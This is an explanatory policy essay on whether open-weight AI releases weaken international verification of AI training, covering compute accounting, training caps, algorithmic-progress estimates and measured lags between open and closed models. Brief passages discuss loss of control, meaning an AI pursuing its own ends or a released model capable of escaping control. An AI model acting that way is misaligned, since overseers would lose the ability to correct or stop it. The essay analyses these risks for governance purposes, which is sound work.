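# Open-weight AI models and the value of verifying who trains AI

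## What verifying AI development is for, and why open release challenges it

Verification of AI development means states checking that each other's AI training follows agreed rules. So far it exists mostly as proposals that borrow from arms control, where inspections and satellite images have let rival governments sign treaties without trusting each other. Some argue that verification is losing its value as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, become more common. If strong models soon become public, or if rivals copy them cheaply, a group can obtain a dangerous capability, such as the means to attack a power grid or help with a biological weapon, without doing the kind of training that inspectors look for. Defenders of verification reply that it only has to cover the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, because new capabilities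 appear there first and every released model had to be trained by someone.

### Making, running and copying a model

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means passing huge quantities of text and other data through the model on specialised chips and adjusting the weights a little at each step to improve the outputs. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require tens of thousands of leading chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

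Using a finished model costs far less than training one. Inference is running a model, which happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of data to change a model's behaviour or add a skill. Harack and colleagues estimate that once a large model is public, people can make small changes to it and run it on a modest scale for thousands of dollars. Much of the dispute over verification comes from that difference in cost. However, newer "reasoning" models do more of their computation during inference, which raises the cost of getting the best results.

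Distillation is a way to copy part of a stronger model's ability at lower cost, in which a developer trains its own model on the stronger model's outputs. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights, so keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent distillation.

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a request, keep logs, suspend an account, repair a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one that people can, as Microsoft (2026) put it in an industry letter, "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes of files. The files fit on an ordinary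 external hard drive, but running the model takes much more hardware.

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, has argued that developers who release weights lose the ability to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. They can still set licence terms, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that these are very effective, and point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source". Developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

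### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would want to know who is training, with how much computation, and under which rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide the work into locating the chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and confirming that tests of a model's abilities are genuine. The rules could vary widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives as examples regular testing for security risks, public disclosure of training computation, and limits on models specialised for military purposes. Verification usually focuses on large training runs because they are hard to hide. The largest models need a great many chips, which inspectors can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Counting chips also lets inspectors calculate how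 large a secret run could be. If a country's known chips can perform C operations in a year, and inspectors have confirmed what A of those operations did, a secret run on those chips that year can use at most C − A. The check succeeds once C − A is smaller than the smallest run the treaty forbids.

States care about verification because few will accept limits on AI development if a rival can secretly break them. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating but neither dares to. Cooperation becomes stable only if the players meet repeatedly and can detect a defection. However, Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of research. They also describe the size of a training run as only "sometimes" a proxy for the model's risk.

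### The argument

Set out as premises, the case against the value of such checks goes as follows.

1. Models near the frontier spread within months. Some developers publish their weights, and others use distillation to copy part of what closed models can do.
2. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
3. People who hold the weights can draw dangerous capability from them through inference and fine-tuning, with no large training run.
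4. Verification of development detects large training runs and not much else.

Therefore, checking who trains prevents less than it would if capable models stayed with their developers.

Premise 1 describes present behaviour, which could change. Kimi K3 illustrates both routes, open release and distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that the model trailed the closed frontier by about six months and judged it "somewhat distilled". A treaty that covered release as well as training would close the release route but leave distillation open.

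Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, but it covers less than it seems to. A released model stays available permanently, but it also stays the same while the frontier advances. Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He recalls that a decade ago, critics of open AI expected the technology to consist of clever algorithms that might leak and let anyone start a frontier laboratory. Instead, people who download weights can use the model but lack the means to improve it.

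Premise 3 creates most of the difficulty for inspectors. Fine-tuning uses so little computation that inspectors could rule it out by bookkeeping only if they brought C − A close to zero, which means accounting for nearly every chip in the country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the same criticism of laws that rely on training thresholds, arguing that they organise duties well for those who train the most advanced models but provide few ways to control those who adapt a downloaded one. The premise is true only of models that already have a dangerous capability, and experiments are needed to determine whether any released model does.

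One might answer premise 4 by extending inspection to inference. Scher and Thiergart consider this, and the approach they find promising is to keep a model's weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. Publishing the weights defeats this plan because copies can then be run elsewhere.

The conclusion is comparative, so checks on training can still prevent a good deal. One reply is that if an agreement had stopped the original training run, there would have been no weights to release and no outputs to distil. The strength of this reply depends on whether the agreement is meant to stop a capability from ever spreading or to govern the newest systems.

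### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards. She observes that the cost of training the best model of the day keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls steeply after somebody first reaches it. Often, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous projects, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as keeping novices from engineering smallpox, has to cover more people and smaller machines every year.

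She compares this to an imaginary history of the atomic bomb in which a weapon requires less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough. Inspections would become steadily more intrusive and less effective. The falling cost of training would be a problem even if no developer released weights, because later developers could train an equivalent model from scratch, but open release makes the problem arrive sooner.

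Toner proposes instead that governments use the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. These include better security for infrastructure, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment. She also favours modest measures to lengthen the buffer, but concedes that it may be too short to help much if AI advances very fast.

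### Three aims, and Amodei's two fears

States might want verification to prevent misuse by small actors such as terrorists and criminals. They might also want it to prevent loss of control over the most capable systems, where an AI pursues its own ends and nobody can stop it. A further aim is to prevent any one state from gaining a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to settle its rivalries on its own terms. Harack and colleagues warn that a rival who sees such a lead coming may start a war to prevent it.

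The argument from open release is strongest against the first aim. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem in Toner's sense, and once suitable weights are public, data-centre inspectors can do nothing about the people who already have the files. An agreement could still allow more time to prepare by delaying the first training of a dangerous model, or its release. Small-actor misuse is also an international problem. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on whether their two governments could coordinate against it.

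Loss of control is different, because the systems people fear most are the newest ones. Toner exempts this risk from her argument and doubts that societies could adapt to it as they have to earlier technologies. Alexander thinks open-weight models add only a limited threat of takeover, because the most advanced closed models stay ahead and, if they are trustworthy, their developers would have months to give warning and prepare. He finds human misuse "more troubling". His reasoning depends on the closed models being trustworthy, and he says nobody yet knows how to align AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend. If a model capable of escaping control did become public, premise 2 would support verification, because the last chance to stop the model would have come before its release.

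Amodei's fears show how the aims differ. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, he ranked two "nightmare scenarios". His primary concern is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He writes that whether anyone releases those models is "irrelevant", and that the most dangerous one may be a model that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His secondary concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this second scenario, because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them and released weights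 cannot be recalled.

The first fear is about a decisive lead, and the second covers both misuse and loss of control. The premises about release don't apply to a secret military model, and checking who trains is a direct way to look for one. But Amodei says that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow, and come within a few months of the American frontier without matching it. If that is right, an inspector who counted only FLOP would underestimate a state that had advanced by distilling other developers' models.

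Two of his remedies are relevant to treaty verification, though none of them is a form of it. He wants to deny China advanced chips, which he says would also reduce the second danger indirectly, by hampering the training of models beyond the reach of US law. This is the reply from origins again, that if fewer strong models are trained, fewer will be released. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that to be effective the testing would need to be global and include the Chinese government's cooperation. A global testing rule would need a way to confirm that each side's tests were genuine.

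Amodei has a commercial interest in the matter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that he denies Anthropic wants to shield its closed-model business, but critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. A Chinese official could also express Amodei's first fear with the countries reversed, and an agreement between the two countries would have to reassure both.

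### Who draws which conclusion

The view that controls on AI development weaken as AI spreads predates the current debate. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) wrote that influencing which systems get built, and how they spread, becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and they urged adaptation as a complement. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that as open-weight models mature, whether defenders can harden and monitor the systems in use matters more than whether adversaries can ever obtain computing power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) is sceptical of the nuclear precedent. It argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly, and that they were at least somewhat enforceable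 because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Chips are a bottleneck for frontier training, but much less of one for running a small model that somebody else has trained. Gomes accepts that training thresholds are weak and would instead move the checks into the hardware, so that chips could attest to what they run. He also warns that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards unmonitored channels.

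Among writers on compute governance, Harack and colleagues come closest to answering Toner. They accept much of what she says about falling costs, since they assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can spread a training run across many small data centres. They still conclude that, with a few years of serious work, states could verify rules on both training and inference in data centres. They prefer to control the creation of models rather than their later uses, because they think agreements about the sources of power hold up better than agreements about power itself. They also concede that released models, which people can modify and run on consumer hardware, are much harder to govern. Toner's view of verification between the great powers is close to theirs. She is pessimistic about using controls built into chips against terrorists, but finds them "potentially promising"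 for verifying agreements between the United States and China.

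## What models of diffusion predict

Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets has a formal counterpart in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which presents a small model of who can train what, and when, as training gets cheaper. Much of the case for checking only the largest training runs follows from this model, as do several objections to doing so.

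### Two effects of cheaper training

A developer invests i dollars in computation. Chips turn the money into a compute budget b, counted in operations, so b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware. Algorithms then turn the budget into performance, p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Putting one function inside the other gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, which is what the model can do in the world. Performance tends to rise smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes some level.

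Both functions improve over time. The price performance of chips used for machine learning has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halved every nine months. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

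The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises for everyone, including those who already spend the most, which they call the performance effect.

The paper illustrates the two effects with three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor has a moderate budget and no such ambition, and an individual has very little money. Some capability X appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. At time 0, none of them can train a model that has X. At time 1 the large investor can, at time 2 the secondary actor can too, and by time 3 even the individual can afford it. By then the large investor's models are far beyond X, and it may have found a further capability that nobody else can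 reach.

Large investors reach dangerous capabilities first, as long as those capabilities require high performance. This assumes only that performance rises with investment, so that the biggest spender has the highest performance at any date and reaches any fixed level before the others. Faster progress shortens the time between one actor reaching a level and the next, but doesn't change their order.

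The basic model makes three assumptions: investment stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and people can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping either of the first two strengthens the leaders, because AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, and frontier developers have stopped publishing many of their methods. Dropping the third helps everyone else. When a developer publishes weights, the cost of having X immediately falls from the cost of training a model to the cost of running one, and the secondary actor and the individual get it on the same day. Pilz and colleagues call this "immediate, irreversible diffusion" and propose that developers give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. Release doesn't change the performance effect, since the large investor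 still reached X first and can still train something better.

### The argument for checking only the frontier

Frontier-only verification is the position that inspectors need to check only the largest current training runs and can ignore smaller runs that reproduce older capabilities. The performance effect is one argument for it.

1. At any given time, the largest training runs produce the highest performance.
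2. A new dangerous capability requires higher performance than any earlier model had.
3. So a new dangerous capability first appears in one of the largest runs.
4. Released, stolen and distilled copies can only come later.

Therefore, inspectors who check every run near the top will know of each new dangerous capability before it becomes public, provided that the tests they use are good enough to find it. The argument does not require weights to stay secret. Pilz and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion, that overseeing large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Inspection gives only advance notice of a capability, which does not ensure that anyone can contain it.

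The first premise is only roughly true, because some developers use computation much more efficiently than others. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week apart and scored in the same range on a widely used index, although Anthropic is thought to have used far less computation than xAI. An inspector who checked only the largest training run could miss an efficient rival, so inspections also need to cover smaller runs. Including runs down to a tenth of the largest would be a natural choice, though that margin may be barely enough.

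Performance ceilings cause a different difficulty. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further investment barely improves it. Near such a ceiling, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller actors catch up. If skill at finding software flaws had a similar ceiling, the large investor would still reach it first and inspectors would still see that happen, but defenders would soon have no better model than attackers. Pilz and colleagues reply that leaders could still run many more copies of their models. That helps if the defence consists of searching a lot of code, but perhaps not otherwise. There is little sign of a general ceiling so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that frontier capability had grown steadily,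 with a possible acceleration in 2024.

Capabilities that favour attackers are a more serious problem. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Defenders would then gain little from having the better model or from inspectors' advance warning of the capability. States would have to prevent the capability from being created, or at least from spreading, which is more than frontier-only verification is meant to do.

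Specialised models contradict the second premise. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousand times less than the language model GPT-3 of the same year and a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Counting chips would not reveal a training run that small, and a developer far from the frontier could carry it out. Pilz and colleagues think that similar biological design tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons, though they still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. They may well be right, but the exceptions would fall in biology, where defence also looks hardest. For these tools, controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders seem more promising than inspecting data centres.

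### How fast a capability gets cheaper

How long the large investor remains the only one with X depends on how fast the required computation falls. If a dangerous capability first requires 10^26 FLOP and this falls by a factor of r each year, the requirement will reach 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the original, after log(100)/log(r) years. That is about 4.2 years for a threefold yearly fall, 2.6 for sixfold, 1.7 for sixteenfold and 1.1 for sixtyfold. Each rate is supported by a published estimate, and which one is closest to the truth matters a good deal for verification.

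The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They model capability as C = k·log(F) + b, where F is training computation, k measures how much additional computation helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

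The estimate is fragile because k is in the denominator of an exponent and was estimated from only twelve models. One Llama generation implies a fourfold yearly fall, and another implies a twentyfold fall. The full range is from no improvement to 50 times a year. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms of their time, whether or not these were the most capable, the central figure rose to 9.

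The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its method is simpler. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis lists the models that reached the score with less computation than any before them, and fits a line through them. In the median line, the computation needed to reach a score falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores with better data puts the factor at about 60.

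MIRI contrasts both results with an older figure of about 3 times a year, from a 2024 paper on which Ho was also the lead author. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three separate estimates, all between roughly 3 and 4 times a year.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ho and colleagues want to isolate how a model's own training computation relates to its capability, so they leave out models distilled from stronger ones. MIRI wants to know how fast followers catch up, so it includes distilled models, since followers will use whatever stronger models they can get. The speed of catching up matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities. The threefold figure also uses older data, from 2012 to 2023, and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. MIRI's data covers 2023 to 2025, when developers were adding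 a lot of further training to make models reason.

Some of the fast progress may be overstated. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has moved into inference. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. The estimated fall in required compute varies widely, from twofold a year at one benchmark score to nearly 30,000-fold at another. A critic suggested that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Excluding them gave a weighted average of 44-fold a year and the same median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim but still preferred the median. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix and got a central estimate of about 10-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 400, which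 they considered unreliable.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews these studies and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author contributed to some of the estimates and openly discusses their weaknesses. MIRI's overall guess is 20, with an interval from 2 to 200. The intervals overlap so much that building a treaty around any one number would be a mistake. At 10 times a year, the hundredfold fall takes two years.

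Most of these estimates assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale, which may be false. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds for much larger models, the computation needed for a capability might fall quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches the amount available to small actors. The waits estimated above would then be too short. But the experiment used very little computation by current standards, so applying its results to frontier models requires a very large extrapolation.

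Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that measured progress looks faster for harder tasks, because an early model might need almost unlimited computation to do them at all. Dangerous capabilities presumably involve harder tasks, so average progress on ordinary benchmarks could be a poor guide to progress in those capabilities.

### Cheap training compared with release

The table gives the results for a capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows how much computation training an equivalent model would require six months later.

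| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2024 estimate, pre-training only | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

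Zvi guesses that Kimi K3 trailed the closed frontier by six months. At every rate in the table, matching a frontier model six months later would still take a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP, which only a large developer could afford. But if someone releases the weights of an equivalent model at that point, anyone can download them. With lags of this length, small actors get a capability from open-weight releases long before they could train a model with it themselves.

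This also gives a rough limit on what rules against release could achieve. If developers kept every model with the capability closed, an actor with 10^24 FLOP would wait 2.6 years at the sixfold rate instead of six months, an added delay of about two years. At the sixtyfold rate, the added delay is only about seven months. An actor with 10^22 FLOP would wait twice as long as one with 10^24, so the rules would delay individuals more than companies. The faster rates also include the help that followers get from distillation, which a ban on release would not remove if followers could still distill closed models.

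### What a cap on training can prevent

Suppose states also agree to cap how much computation anyone may use in a training run. The dangerous capability still requires 10^26 FLOP.

If a training cap of 10^25 FLOP binds every developer who could afford a larger run, nobody trains a model with the capability, so nobody can release or distil one. But a single capable developer outside the agreement could train such a model and publish it, which would give the capability to all the developers the cap binds.

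If the cap is 10^27, a developer can train the model lawfully. Other states may learn through verification that the run took place, and perhaps what the model can do, but a comparable open-weight model will follow after the usual lag. For this capability, the states gain only the time until that model appears. The cap still prevents anything that requires more than 10^27.

If a model with the capability is already public, neither cap affects it. States that sign an agreement then can only limit the model's successors.

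The cap at 10^25 also becomes less effective over time. At the sixfold rate, better algorithms bring the capability under the cap after 1.3 years, and at the sixtyfold rate after about seven months. The slower rates seem more appropriate here, because MIRI's figures describe developers catching up with an existing model, which they can learn from and which proves that the capability is possible. Under a cap that binds everyone, there is no such model. Progress might slow further if, as Epoch AI suspects, much of the measured improvement came from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, since the cap would stop the scaling. Still, even the threefold rate brings the capability under the cap in about two years. States would have to lower the cap repeatedly or accept that they had only delayed the capability.

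Lowering the cap makes inspection harder, because C − A, the computation that inspectors cannot account for, has to stay below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) draws on a forecast in which the computing stock available for AI grows by a factor of 2.25 each year. If the cap has to fall sixfold each year while the stock grows at that rate, the share of chips that inspectors can tolerate missing falls by a factor of 13.5 each year. This quantifies Toner's uranium comparison. Inspectors who could tolerate missing a tenth of the world's AI chips in the first year could miss less than 1% in the second.

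Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few actors have access to the capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and even then might not fully control the capability's spread.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation, such as 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers. A relative threshold is a fraction of the computation used in the largest training run so far, so it rises when a larger run takes place. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected the total computation available for AI, estimated how much of it developers would spend on training, and divided that amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017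 to 2023. Their median forecasts are as follows.

| Year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Models above 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The first two columns are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Yearly additions above 10^25 still grow, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the relative count stays almost flat. The 90% interval for models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 is wide, from 103 to 306, and the relative count for that year could be from 7 to 35.

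Kumar and Manning warn that their data include only notable models, so their absolute counts are probably too low. They also count only released models, so an inspectorate looking for secret military projects would have more training runs to find. Even so, an international body could manage a steady load of about fifteen models a year.

The drawback of the relative threshold is that it soon stops covering any particular capability. Suppose the dangerous model is the largest yet trained, at 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. Kumar and Manning report that training runs have been growing 4 to 5 times a year. If they grow 4.5 times a year and the computation required for the capability falls sixfold, the ratio of required computation to the threshold shrinks 27-fold a year. The two meet after about eight months, and from then on a developer can train an equivalent model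 without coming under the rules. This takes about eleven months if required computation falls threefold a year, and about five if it falls sixtyfold. A relative threshold therefore stops covering a capability at roughly the time when open-weight models may be acquiring it.

A relative threshold, which rises with the frontier, suits someone concerned about loss of control over the newest systems or a rival's decisive lead. Raising the threshold is the wrong direction for preventing misuse, because more models with dangerous capabilities then fall below it. An absolute threshold doesn't solve that problem either. If it stays at 10^26, it covers more models each year but misses cheaper ones that later acquire the capability it was meant to control. To keep covering that capability, states would have to keep lowering the threshold until it applied to very small developers. Bernardi and colleagues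 likewise say that absolute targets might someday require oversight of individual citizens. They think relative targets may remain feasible, but only if societies adapt to the capabilities those targets don't cover.

### Whether the time is long enough

If checks on the frontier mostly provide warning, their value depends on how people can use that warning. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds by where it interrupts the path from a model to a disaster, and none of them requires keeping the model from attackers. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberattackers. Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage from successful attacks, as spare capacity and rapid repair plans would for a power grid.

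Toner adds that the adaptation buffer begins when somebody can clearly forecast a capability, which can be before the capability exists. Better testing and forecasting therefore lengthen the buffer, as does a later release. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its Deep Research system was close to giving such help.

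The available time is therefore W + H + L, where W is the warning before anyone could train the model, H is how long a cap delays that training, and L is the lag before an equivalent open-weight model appears. A defence is ready in time if preparing it takes no longer than this total. If W is zero and L is six months, the cap at 10^25 raises the total from six months to 1.8 years at the sixfold rate. That might be enough time to repair known flaws in important software, or to write and enforce a rule on DNA orders.

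The main objection is that some defences take longer to build than any lag anyone expects. Toner's own list of defences includes reworking the security of infrastructure operators across an economy and developing a universal flu vaccine. The first involves many organisations, some with old equipment and little money, and the second is an unsolved scientific problem with no reliable schedule. She writes that she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. She argues that effort spent on using the buffer achieves more than effort spent on denying access forever. That can be true even if, for a few capabilities, the buffer runs out before the defence exists. In those cases, states have the most reason to want a binding cap, despite the burden of maintaining it.

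The lag can also be zero. Toner mentions the possibility that new techniques will suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual improvements made after a model's main training usually help as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30. This is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and such improvements may help with some tasks and not others. But if a developer had lawfully trained a model at 10^25 FLOP and published it, an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation would give anyone with the files a capability that was expected to require 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would have no large training run to detect.

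## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

To measure the lag L, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that it matches, and count the months between the two releases. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the lag was a little over four months.

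### What counts as a match

An open-weight model usually scores between two successive closed models, so its measured lag depends on which of the two it is compared with. Epoch AI rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 153.5. The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which on these scores was the first closed model to pass 151.6.

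A definition removes the ambiguity. Let F(t) be the best score that any closed model had reached by date t. If an open-weight model with score s comes out on date T, its lag is

L = T − max{t : F(t) ≤ s}

which is the time since closed models pulled ahead of it. This gives Kimi K2.6 a lag of five months. AISI counts from the release of the matched model instead, which tends to produce a longer lag from the same scores. A difference of a month or two between published figures may therefore come from the counting.

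### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had taken 3.5 months on average to catch up on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 there was no lag for about seven weeks because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

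Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous, since a model that is probably worse can pass it. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

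The difference in scores also supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points over those months, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024. Six or seven months seems the better estimate of how long people wait for an open-weight model as good as today's best closed one, while they wait roughly four months for one that testers can't reliably tell apart from it. The apparent rise from three months to four means little, because the interval around the earlier estimate includes four and Epoch AI changed how it averages.

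The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, reached a similar result by another method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when θ = δ. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task 10% of the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 53% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

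Z.ai itself claimed a smaller lag, placing GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which would put it two months behind at most. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a private test of software engineering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

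For verification, the training computation behind these scores matters as much as the dates. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 but labels that figure speculative. If both are about right, an open-weight model came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, with less than a tenth of the computation. That is a little faster than the sixtyfold yearly fall that MIRI reported, and distillation may have helped. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all released in the last two months of 2025, each took between 4.2 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors who checked only training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have missed all four open-weight models. They would have checked GPT-5, which reached roughly the same level first, as defenders of frontier-only verification would expect.

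### AISI's tests of hacking ability

Average capability is a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI measured cyber capability directly. It used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, reverse engineering or breaking cryptography. Eighteen tasks suit people with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 suit experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

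GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These comparisons didn't change when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

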